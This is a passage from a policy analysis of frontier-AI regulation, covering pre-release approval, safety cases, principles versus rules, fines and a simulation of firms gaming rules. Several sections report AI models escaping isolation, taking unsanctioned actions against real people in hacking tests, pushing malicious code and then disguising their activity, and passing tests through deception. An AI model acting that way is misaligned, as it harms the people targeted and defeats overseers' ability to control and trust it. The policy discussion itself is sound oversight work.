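If the regulator can look inside the service, a simpler remedy is to require every model behind it to pass separately. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the regulator sees only outputs. Singh and colleagues make that assumption because trade-secret protections often prevent regulators from looking inside, but a legislature can make access a condition of the license. For frontier developers, granting access seems a small demand compared with meeting pass marks raised to near perfection.

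The theorem covers only providers that know how their own service performs and respond rationally to expected profits, and only harms that show up in the tests. It has little bearing on a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test.

### OpenAI as applicant and reviewer

OpenAI has begun to apply a version of this regime to itself. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argued that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

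OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's lifecycle into three stages. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI will halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
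| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | The model's own alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public | Alignment, filters and investigations after the fact |

A review before the first release to employees closes a gap in the state laws, whose requirements mostly begin when a model is released to outsiders. OpenAI says that researchers can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so in the research stage it depends on isolation, which engineers can test. It continually has its strongest models attack the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The table also shows that the evidence is weakest when the model moves to employees' computers, because much of that isolation disappears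 and the safety argument relies on alignment.

OpenAI also judges its own applications. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the board oversees them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, since updated, let the company's leadership approve or reject the group's recommendations. There is some evidence that these reviews restrain the company. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run, and from September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. But the September pause followed an escape. Stronger evidence would be a case in which reviewers refused permission because a safety case was incomplete, before anything had gone wrong.

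### Approval in Washington

The US government has moved toward approval before release without a law requiring it. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That same month, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group ARI, the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, both call the result a de facto licensing regime.

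In August, officials briefed companies on a framework for assessing models before release. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that participation is voluntary and that the framework covers only American developers of proprietary models, not open ones. The government has not published the framework, and the June order called for it to be classified.

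The exemption is hard to defend as safety policy. A company can withdraw a proprietary model or add safeguards to it, but it can't recall an open one from everybody who has downloaded it. If any release deserves a review beforehand, it is the one that nobody can reverse. (Gizmodo gives the apparent reasoning as the hope that outside developers will find and fix an open model's flaws.)

Secrecy makes the framework harder to game, since a company can't design around a number it hasn't seen. It also hides whether officials apply the same standard to everyone. A company that is refused approval has no published criterion to cite in an appeal, and when a model goes ahead, outsiders can't tell whether it passed, avoided review or benefited from political connections. ARI wants penalties that don't depend on "political whims" and a clearly defined procedure for blocking a model.

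Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, he promised "much-needed oversight" of the most advanced AI development. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the administration is already doing. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve advanced models before release, and independent verification organizations would test them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had earlier proposed that developers above a compute threshold be required to undergo government testing of their models before bringing them to market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

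The two rival bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, also let the government block dangerous models. A power to block differs from an approval requirement when the regulator is slow or short of staff. If officials do nothing, the model stays in the laboratory under an approval requirement but goes on sale under a power to block. However, SAFE would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment too. An approval requirement that applies only to release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which mainly involved a model that OpenAI never released.

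Testing can be dangerous. Britain's government AI testing institute reported in August that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during its hacking tests. Gizmodo recounts that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get a developer to accept malicious code into a live software project, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Medical regulators face a similar problem with experimental drugs, so they require permission for the trial as well as for the sale. An AI regime that relies on test evidence would need to approve the test conditions before testing begins.

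### Delay and its side effects

Every approval regime delays some products that turn out to be safe. For AI, such delays could weaken security, because defenders need new models to find flaws before attackers do. If approval covers only release, delay can also widen the gap between a company's internal models and the models outsiders have examined. A developer whose application takes six months may use the model during that time to build the next one.

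Deadlines are the usual remedy for slow reviews, but they can make the reviews worse. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline had serious safety problems more often than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed the data. A legislature should at least ensure that a missed deadline doesn't count as approval, or applicants will have a reason to submit more material than reviewers can read in time.

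The regulator's capacity matters more in these regimes than the wording of the statute. The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied on a new under secretary of commerce to write the rules and license verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line among the bill's definitions created the post. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), that official would have had 180 days for each of three sets of rules, one of them covering the minimum content of safety frameworks. A small office with that workload would have to keep every applicant waiting or rely on the applicants' own summaries, which would make the safety case a formality.

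### Who can afford an application

A $20 million review costs 0.2 percent of a $10 billion research budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. Large developers can also spread the cost, keep specialists who know the reviewer's habits, and reuse an argument that has already succeeded. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill, addresses this concern by stating that new requirements should not bar new entrants (U.S. Congress, 2024).

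Compute thresholds would exempt most small companies. For the rest, the government could base fees on revenue or pay for the basic tests itself. It shouldn't lower the standard of evidence for a small developer, because a model that can help design a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether its developer has 50 employees or 5,000.

Large developers may also shape the standard, since reviewers depend on them for expertise. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill. One critic, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called a leaked discussion draft of it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably an obstacle to stopping a dangerous release. Any company that expects to apply for licenses every few months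 has a strong interest in what counts as enough evidence, and the public has few representatives who can argue about it in the same detail.

### When nobody can prove the model safe

The most serious objection is that the proof may not exist. In a 2024 report on safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four arguments a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to test, but that argument stops holding as models improve. A developer that has relied on it will be reluctant to find a new dangerous ability. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky described that pressure when the company dropped its commitment to pause.

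Controls can fail in ways nobody has listed, as the two escapes at OpenAI showed. Trustworthiness is even harder to prove, because a deceptive model would also produce good test results. If the law requires proof of trustworthiness, a strict reviewer will refuse every sufficiently capable model, which turns the regime into a ban. A lenient reviewer will accept whatever the best-prepared applicant can produce, and that will become the standard.

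Supporters of the regime can answer that uncertainty is the reason for it. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, somebody has to bear the risk of being wrong, and under the present state laws the public does. That argument is strongest for a model that could cause irreversible harm and weakest for one only slightly more capable than those already on sale. The regime also leaves room for limited approvals. A reviewer could permit training in isolation but refuse internal use, or approve a model for 1,000 vetted users for six months and make the developer apply again with what it has learned. The developer would then have to support a much narrower claim, about particular users and a limited time, and the reviewer could check whether it had held up when the developer reapplied.

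## Broad principles and anti-avoidance clauses

A company can train a model to just under a compute threshold, divide an update into steps too small to trigger a review, or write a framework that promises little, because it knows in advance where each rule's limit is. A broad duty, such as taking reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, has no fixed limit. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations knows that it is below California's threshold, but it cannot calculate whether its care was reasonable. The further its conduct departs from the purpose of the duty, the more likely a court is to rule against it.

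Legislators in California and New York have tried to write such duties for frontier AI, but neither attempt became law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, included a duty of reasonable care. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on much older broad duties in unfair competition and public nuisance law.

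An anti-avoidance clause is narrower than a broad principle. It leaves the detailed rules in place but lets officials disregard an arrangement that a company made mainly to escape them. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, argues that principles need detailed rules beneath them in some areas, and that regulators need principles to defeat companies that exploit gaps in the rules. Her later paper, *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010), describes a regulator without such principles as "largely impotent" against a firm that has gamed the rules, because the regulator has no basis for a case.

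### When a broad duty is cheaper than a rule

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the classic economic analysis, distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. Legislators or officials work out the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court or regulator works out the content of a standard, such as "drive safely", afterward. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to use because each company has to predict what the law requires of it and each court has to decide the question again.

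The choice depends heavily on how often the situation arises. Suppose officials would spend $6 million researching and writing a detailed rule for testing AI models, but only $500,000 writing a standard that requires "adequate" testing. Applying the rule to one model costs the developer and the regulator $10,000 between them, while arguing over what is adequate costs $120,000. For *n* models, the totals are:

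```
rule:      $6,000,000 + $10,000 × n
standard:    $500,000 + $120,000 × n
equal when n = 5,500,000 / 110,000 = 50
```

If five developers each release four models a year, they reach 50 models in two and a half years. A rule that becomes outdated after two years covers 40 models and costs $6.4 million, compared with $5.3 million for the standard. If the rule lasts five years, it covers 100 models and costs $7 million, compared with $12.5 million for the standard. A speed limit applies to millions of journeys and stays useful for decades, so it easily repays the cost of writing it. Frontier AI has few companies and changes quickly, both of which favor a standard.

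Kaplow's other main point favors rules. People are more likely to follow the law if they can find out what it requires without much effort or expense. A standard that covers every dangerous act may still do little to change companies' behavior if they can't tell what it requires until a court has ruled.

The calculation above also leaves out gaming. Suppose loopholes in the rule allow an average of $100,000 of extra expected harm per model, and the standard has none. Each use of the rule then costs society $110,000, only $10,000 less than the standard, and the break-even point rises from 50 models to 550. But a legislature can also respond to gaming by making the rule more detailed. In an encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), Kaplow notes that the extra complexity can be worthwhile when people use schemes to get around simple tax rules.

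### Companies can game a standard too

Standards can have loopholes too. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied tax and company accounts in Britain, used the term "creative compliance" for letter-of-the-law compliance. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), McBarnet applied the idea to a tax office that aimed to secure compliance, even though some taxpayers were using compliance to frustrate its policy. Detailed rules make creative compliance easier, but McBarnet and Whelan did not think broad principles would end it. Companies press for guidance on what a principle means, and their advisers then treat the guidance as a rule.

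*Constructing Compliance* (Picciotto, 2004) describes an example from British tax law. Britain taxed resident companies on their worldwide income, and in the late 19th and early 20th centuries the courts decided that a company was resident wherever its "central management and control" took place. Under this standard, which looked to substance, the courts found in 1906 that De Beers was resident in Britain. The mining company had its head office and all its mines in South Africa, but its directors took the important decisions in London. Over a few decades, precedent gave the standard a boundary that advisers could plan around. Once they knew that the directors' decisions mattered, they could arrange for directors to make those decisions somewhere else. In 1967 the broadcaster David Frost formed a partnership with a Bahamian company to handle his television work outside Britain. The tax authority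 called the company a sham, but the courts found that it was properly managed and controlled in the Bahamas.

Picciotto adds that the two sides may honestly disagree about what a rule is for. William Vestey, whose family's meat business was a pioneer of international tax planning, told a royal commission that he only wanted to pay the same tax as his foreign competitors. If a company and a regulator disagree about a rule's purpose, telling the company to follow that purpose won't resolve the dispute.

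*Certainty and Discretion in New Zealand Regulation* observes that lawyers have tended to see certainty and discretion as opposites. John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, argued in 2002 that this holds only for simple and stable activities. He thought principles could produce more certainty than rules where the activity is complex, changes quickly and involves a lot of money. Every patch to a detailed code creates new boundaries and inconsistencies for advisers to exploit, until nobody can predict how the whole code will apply.

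His best evidence came from nursing homes. In the late 1980s, Australian inspectors used 31 broad standards, such as whether a home had a homelike environment, while American inspectors had more than 500 specific ones. John and Valerie Braithwaite found that the Australian inspectors agreed with each other more reliably. No American inspector could check everything, so the result depended on which standards each inspector happened to pursue. The Australian inspectors had to talk to residents and staff and form an overall judgment. But an AI developer has more money and more lawyers than a nursing home to contest an inspector's judgment.

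Braithwaite proposed writing tax law as binding principles, with detailed rules as examples. If a taxpayer satisfied a rule in a way that defeated the principle, the principle would prevail. Ordinary taxpayers could follow the examples, but a company couldn't rely on them to protect an unusual scheme. Picciotto supports this design but would apply it throughout the tax code, instead of adding one anti-avoidance principle to thousands of pages of rules.

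### British banks before and after 2008

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the best-known regulator to call itself principles-based. Its 11 Principles for Businesses included duties to act with integrity and to treat customers fairly, though its handbook ran to several thousand pages. Supporters expected companies to focus on results instead of ticking boxes. In September 2007, Northern Rock, a mortgage bank under the FSA's supervision, suffered a run, and the wider financial crisis followed. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, concluded that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Critics blamed the FSA's "light touch" and said it had trusted banks to behave well.

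Black thinks the principles took too much of the blame. She distinguishes formal principles-based regulation, where the rulebook contains principles, from substantive principles-based regulation, where supervisors discuss their purpose with companies and check results. The FSA had ranked Northern Rock as relatively low impact but was still supposed to monitor the bank on a "close and continuous" basis. Its monitoring was actually remote and occasional, though the organization as a whole believed it was doing much more.

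The same regulator was much more demanding about the sale of financial products to the public. It required companies to show that they treated customers fairly at every stage, from designing a product to dealing with complaints, and to send mystery shoppers to check their own sales staff. Some companies offered customer satisfaction surveys as proof that they had sold suitable products. The FSA rejected this because customers often can't judge a complicated product and may be happy with a bad one. The companies were relying on a convenient proxy, and a supervisor who understood the principle's purpose could refuse it. The share of enforcement cases that were based on principles alone rose from 30 percent in 2006–2007 to 44 percent a year later.

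After the crisis, the FSA kept its principles but increased its supervisory staff by 30 percent and began interviewing candidates for influential posts at financial companies, rejecting 25 after 332 interviews. Its successor added a twelfth principle in 2023, requiring companies to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FSA's record is useful for AI because similar principles worked poorly where its supervisors relied on a bank's account of itself and rather better where they demanded evidence and argued about it.

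### Tax law's test for hollow transactions

Courts have been deciding whether to disregard artificial tax schemes for about a century. American judges developed the economic substance doctrine for this purpose, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. When the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has to pass both parts of a test to earn its tax benefits:

1. Apart from federal income tax, the transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way.
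2. The taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it, again apart from federal income tax.

A scheme by Colgate-Palmolive shows how the test works. The company had made a gain of about $105 million by selling a subsidiary in 1988 and wanted a loss to offset it. Merrill Lynch designed a partnership between Colgate and a Dutch bank that paid no US tax on its share of the profits. In November 1989 the partnership bought $175 million of notes from Citicorp and sold them 24 days later for the same price. The buyers paid $140 million in cash and agreed to make variable payments, worth about $35 million, over several years.

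Nobody knew in advance what the variable payments would total, so a Treasury regulation told the seller to spread the cost of the notes evenly over the six tax years in which it could receive payments. The partnership could therefore deduct only a sixth of the cost in the first year:

```
first-year gain on paper = $140 million − ($175 million / 6) ≈ $111 million
```

The partnership reported this gain, although it was not real, and allocated more than 80 percent of it to the untaxed Dutch bank. It deducted the rest of the cost later, which produced losses on paper. By then Colgate had bought out most of the Dutch bank's share, and it claimed about $85 million of the losses.

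Every step followed the regulation's arithmetic. But the partnership sold the notes for the same price it had paid, so the sale barely changed its economic position, and the courts found no serious purpose except the tax loss. The Tax Court rejected the scheme in 1997, and a federal appeals court largely agreed in 1998, though it let the partnership deduct about $6 million in real losses. The courts used the judge-made version of the test, but the scheme would also fail both parts of the 2010 version. One appeals judge dissented and suspected the majority of applying something like a "smell test" to a transaction that complied with the law.

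Losing such a case used to cost a company little more than the tax it had avoided, plus interest and fees. Congress therefore added a penalty in 2010 of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer hadn't disclosed the transaction. At the higher rate, a company that tries to save $30 million in tax pays a $12 million penalty if the scheme fails. Before fees and interest, it still comes out ahead on average unless its chance of losing exceeds 71 percent (30/42). A clause that only makes the company pay the tax it would have owed deters even less, because failure then costs almost nothing extra.

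### What the tax experience shows about enforcement

Researchers have few good measurements of what these clauses achieve. China adopted a general anti-avoidance rule in the corporate tax law that took effect in 2008, and a 2019 study by Sidney Leung, Grant Richardson and Grantley Taylor found that the rule curbed avoidance by listed companies. But the same law cut the main corporate tax rate from 33 to 25 percent, so the rule's effect is hard to isolate. Counting court cases wouldn't show how effective a clause is either, because it may work mainly by deterring advisers from selling schemes in the first place.

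Officials have also been reluctant to use the power. Until 2022, more than a decade after Congress created the economic substance penalty, the Internal Revenue Service required its examiners to get an executive's approval before imposing it. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* describes anti-abuse provisions as notoriously difficult to apply, especially in countries whose tax law otherwise consists of many detailed rules. It also calls them arguably essential, because people who see others escape tax may become less willing to pay their own.

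Who must prove a scheme's purpose is also contentious. In Australia, the taxpayer has to show that the tax office was wrong to find avoidance. *The Burden of Proof in Taxation Disputes* argues that placing the burden on taxpayers accused of fraud or evasion offends procedural fairness and legal certainty, and extends the analysis to Australia's general anti-avoidance rule. The argument for the tax office is that the company knows why it entered a transaction and has the documents. A fair compromise would make the regulator produce some evidence of avoidance before the company has to explain itself.

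### An anti-avoidance clause for AI thresholds

The American test would work well against a developer that divides its research budget among affiliates to stay below a spending threshold. If the split changes nothing else, it fails both parts of the test, and a regulator could add the budgets together.

The test would work badly against redesigned products. Nvidia made its A800 chip only to fit the export rule, so the chip would fail the second part of the test. But a carmaker that cuts emissions only because of a legal limit would fail it too, even though the limit exists to cut emissions. A safety regulator has to ask whether a change serves the purpose of the rule, and can't treat complying with the rule as an improper motive.

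Canada's general anti-avoidance rule includes that step. A court first looks for a tax benefit and a tax motive, then asks whether the transaction frustrates the object or spirit of the provisions involved. Applying the rule in 2005, the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a bank's $120 million purchase and leaseback of truck trailers, because the bank had claimed depreciation on what it paid, as the law intended. The court rejected a scheme for selling losses to unrelated investors. Under a similar clause, officials could have argued that the A800 still gave Chinese developers most of what the export rule was meant to deny them.

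Even this version would miss the hardest cases. A developer that uses distillation to build a very capable model below 10^26 operations can say that it only wanted to save money. An anti-avoidance clause can apply to that developer only if motive doesn't matter, and the clause would then be a power to designate dangerous models, like the one the European Commission already has. Officials should use that power for efficient models and keep the anti-avoidance clause for arrangements that make no sense except as a way around the rule.

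### Starting with principles and moving toward rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for regulating frontier AI by principles. It recommends starting with high-level duties, such as keeping risks to an acceptable level, while regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how developers comply. It also recommends that governments urgently build up their regulators' expertise, and that the duties become more specific as good practices emerge. Some duties could be specific from the start, such as which categories of information developers report about their models. Only frontier developers would face this demanding supervision.

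Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if some are wrong. Events in 2025 and 2026 are relevant to all seven.

| Assumption in 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still true: OpenAI's models twice reached the internet by routes its engineers had missed |
| Many safety practices are new | True of safety cases and tests for deception; less true of isolating a training run or reporting an incident |
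| Developers are best placed to invent better practices | Mostly true, though METR and Redwood Research, not only OpenAI, investigated the July break-in |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Stronger than before: Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, citing competition |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Still true in Europe, where a lead negotiator of the AI Act says the AI Office is short of staff |
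| Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested: no American state has publicly ruled on whether a framework is good enough |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | True of the largest companies; doubtful for a small developer that crosses a compute threshold |

The assumption that regulators can judge company practices matters most, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that they lack expertise. Schuett and colleagues reply that a regulator can recognize a poor safety case without being able to write a good one, and can hire outside experts. This is plausible, since a restaurant critic can judge food without being able to cook. But Northern Rock's supervisors failed at judging the bank, not at writing rules, because they rarely looked closely enough.

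Schuett and colleagues admit that the conflict of incentives could support either approach, because companies may abuse the freedom that principles give them or may game detailed rules. California has since given developers much of that freedom without the recommended supervision. The disputes over frameworks therefore count against a policy that Schuett and colleagues did not recommend, but they show what may happen if a legislature adopts principles without supervision.

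Regulators could now start moving toward rules in a few areas. They know enough to require developers to isolate certain training runs, or to report any loss of control within a fixed number of days, but not enough to specify how a developer must prove that a model isn't deceiving it. Schuett and colleagues also point out that regulation can develop in the other direction. American nuclear regulators began with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later made their approach more principle-based.

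### The mixture in Europe's Code of Practice

The EU has come closest to this arrangement. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice divides the AI Act's broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risks into ten commitments, each with more specific measures. For example, signatories commit to adopting appropriate safety mitigations that keep working under adversarial pressure. The measures under this commitment suggest methods, such as filtering training data or monitoring what users ask, but leave the choice to the provider.

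Other measures are close to ordinary rules. Signatories must consider four named risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A provider has two days to report that its model caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report a death. The drafters wrote precise requirements where they knew what they wanted and left room for judgment where the science is unsettled, much as Schuett and colleagues advised.

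The Code also has an interpretation clause, in which signatories accept that the purpose of its commitments and measures is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Because AI develops so quickly, the clause recommends "purposive interpretation" to keep the chapter "effective, relevant, and future-proof". If a developer satisfied the wording of a measure with a test it knew to be useless, the AI Office could cite this clause against it. But a developer can also appeal to purpose, as OpenAI in effect did when it argued that a model without long-range autonomy didn't need safeguards against misalignment. The clause helps the side with the better safety argument only if the official hearing the dispute can judge which argument is better.

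The Code states that adherence to it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory can therefore use the Code as a guide, but it can't be sure of protection if it follows only the Code's letter and not its purpose.

### Duties too vague to enforce

Courts can strike down a broad duty for being too vague. In 2015 the US Supreme Court struck down part of a criminal sentencing law that covered offenses involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". A legislature might use similar words in a law about AI. The justices objected that judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and guess how risky it was, but said they did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. A legislature can make an AI duty less likely to be struck down by tying it to what a particular developer did and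 knew at the time. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil regulation of businesses than in criminal law.

Broad principles can also fail to give companies fair notice of what is prohibited. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two broadcasters because the federal regulator had changed its interpretation after the broadcasts. An AI regulator that reads a new requirement into an old principle should expect the same challenge unless it announces the new reading first. Companies can therefore use a loophole without penalty until the regulator announces a reading that closes it, but this is still better than leaving the loophole open permanently.

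Uncertainty can also make honest companies too cautious. Black calls this a paradox of compliance, because principles are supposed to leave room for innovation, but companies that can't predict what enforcers will accept often behave conservatively. Suppose a developer has already tested a model properly, but $3 million of extra tests would cut its chance of a $50 million penalty by ten percentage points. It will buy the tests to save an expected $5 million, even if nobody learns anything from them. A bolder competitor may do too little. Some wasted testing is acceptable for a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon, but the same uncertainty would be hard to justify for a customer-service chatbot.

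### Safe harbors that bring the edge back

Regulators usually respond to complaints about uncertainty by publishing guidance. If they promise not to punish anyone who follows it, they create a safe harbor, and companies can again look for the limit of what is allowed. The FSA tried to avoid this when it began to confirm guidance written by industry bodies. It said the guidance would be a "shield" and not a "sword", meaning that following it would help a company defend itself, but departing from it wouldn't prove a breach. The guidance was not a formal safe harbor, though the FSA would have been reluctant to pursue a company that had followed it.

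Guidance written by an industry can also lower the standard. For example, if a regulator agreed to protect companies that followed the Frontier Model Forum's advice on counting computation, it would replace a broad duty to report computation honestly with a narrower one that suited the companies.

A regulator can still give honest companies some security. It can approve a described plan in advance, as tax authorities do when they issue rulings, and make the approval void if the company left out a material fact. It can also let guidance expire after a year and deny protection to a company that knew its conduct would defeat the rule's purpose. These conditions intentionally leave some uncertainty for companies close to the limit of what the rule allows, since a company that wants complete safety can stay well within it.

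### Supervisors who lack skill or independence

Broad duties give officials a great deal of power. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should grant this power only if supervision can achieve the objective, no other form of regulation can, and the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. The article concludes that supervision of frontier developers meets these conditions. The first condition is the hardest to meet in practice, because it depends on hiring people whom the same developers would like to employ at much higher salaries.

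*Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (Ford, 2010) defends principles-based regulation against critics who thought the crisis had discredited it. But it stresses that the approach needs regulators who are skilled and independent of the industry. These two requirements can conflict in AI safety, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer or may want to.

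Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices. That would have helped officials who learned about OpenAI's escapes from public announcements, but American banking shows the risk. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners at large banks before the financial crisis. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor it had asked to review its failures, reported that its staff were too deferential to the banks and afraid to contradict their own superiors.

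Governments can rotate supervisors between companies, delay their moves into industry jobs, and have a second team review important decisions. Publishing the reasons for those decisions, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, would also help. Other developers would learn what the duty requires, and outsiders could see whether two companies with similar evidence had received the same decision. But each published decision would make the duty a little more like a rule, so the regulator would need to be free to depart from its earlier decisions when a developer had plainly designed its conduct around them.

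## Audits, penalties and amendments after a rule is in force

Developers learn a little more about where the limit is from each decision a regulator publishes, and some will plan around it. Companies look for the cheapest conduct a rule allows. Officials discover some of this conduct, penalize whatever breaks the rule, and amend the wording to cover the rest. Companies then start looking again. How well a rule works depends largely on how heavily violations are penalized and whether officials can close gaps as fast as companies find them.

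### What the maximum fines amount to

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's cap of 3 percent of turnover far exceeds the €15 million alternative, while California's cap stays at $1 million per violation.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $600 million |
| Share of yearly revenue | 0.005% | 3% |
| Time the company takes to earn it | 26 minutes | 11 days |
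| Expected fine at a 10 percent chance of paying | $100,000 | $60 million |
| Chance of paying at which the fine outweighs a $50 million gain | None is high enough | 8.3% |

The $50 million stands for what the company might gain by skipping a promised test and releasing a model a few weeks early. A single California fine could not deter that, even if the company were certain to be fined.

California's figure is per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The three violations that The Midas Project alleges against OpenAI would cost at most $3 million, which this company earns in about 80 minutes. The state would have to prove 600 violations to match the European maximum. A percentage also keeps up with a company's growth, unlike a fixed sum. The EU's €15 million alternative matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million, but it could be severe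 for them. For a provider with €50 million in turnover, it is 30 percent of a year's turnover.

These amounts are maximums, and neither government has announced such a fine against a frontier developer. The chance of detection may matter more than the size of the fine. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without mandatory outside verification, California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the expert report on which California based SB 53. That report used the tobacco industry to show that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available.

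No fine reaches a company that complies only on paper, so officials who want to change its behavior have to amend the rule.

### Eighty simulated firms

Too few AI companies have been through a cycle of audits, penalties and amendments for anyone to measure what amendments achieve. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates the cycle with 80 artificial firms. Each firm chooses among seven strategies, from exceeding the legal standard to openly breaking it. Firms learn by trial and error which strategies are profitable, and sometimes copy a profitable competitor. The simulation covers five regimes, with 30 runs of 240 periods for each.

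He wanted to know how many firms would settle just inside the legal limit. If a firm's level of risk is *r* and the rule allows risk up to a threshold *θ*, then:

```
boundary mass = share of firms for which 0 ≤ θ − r ≤ ε
```

The threshold starts at 0.58 and *ε* is 0.045, so at first a firm counts if it complies narrowly, with a risk between 0.535 and 0.58. He compared a vague rule with a "computable" one, which is precise enough for software to check.

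| Regime | Boundary mass | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never changed | 0.367 | 0.175 |
| Computable rule, never changed | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Computable rule, updated when harm or clustering rises | 0.409 | 0.194 |
| Computable rule, adjusted by a regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.183 |
| Computable rule, updated, with randomized audits and a check on outcomes | 0.380 | 0.177 |

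Making the rule computable moved three or four more of the 80 firms to the edge. A clearer rule also gives the regulator cleaner measurements, which could make firms appear to cluster even if none had moved, so He tracked the regulator's readings separately from the firms' conduct. Clustering rose much more in the readings than in the conduct, from 0.281 to 0.403, so an official who saw only the readings would have overestimated the change in behavior.

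Ordinary updating reduced harm a little but barely changed the clustering, because many firms moved to the new boundary. The regulator that learned by trial and error did better, but it changed the rules about 13 times as much as ordinary updating did. Real companies would struggle to follow a rule that changed so often.

The last regime worked best, on the same audit budget. It randomized which firms it audited and intervened at signs of harm, even if a firm had stayed within the threshold. He then removed these features one at a time in a smaller set of runs. Removing the randomized audits raised harm only from 0.177 to 0.179, while removing the outcome check raised it to 0.197, which eliminated the benefit. The outcome check also accounted for more of the drop in clustering. Replacing both features with a third more auditing left harm at 0.196.

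He invented all the costs and harms in the model. Exploiting a loophole costs a firm about a third as much as ordinary compliance and does more than three times the harm, so firms that learn from profit will drift toward loopholes. The simulation shows that such assumptions are enough to produce clustering, but it doesn't measure how much real companies cluster. One result also depends on the definition, because the last regime no longer reduces clustering if *ε* is 0.08 instead of 0.045.

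Even the best regime only brought harm back to about its level under the vague rule that was never changed, and firms still chose strategies near or beyond the edge about 80 percent of the time. He concludes that regulators who write clear rules should expect companies to study them, not that clear rules are a mistake. He would also have the outcome check lead to a review or a closer audit instead of automatic liability, and would randomize only the choice of whom to inspect, so that nobody has to obey a hidden rule.

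The outcome check is the hardest part to copy for frontier AI because it depends on harm that officials can see, even if late and imperfectly, and they can't see the harm from a catastrophe until it happens. They would have to use smaller events, such as a model leaving its test environment, but the state reporting laws don't now cover most such events.

### A model that finds old loopholes

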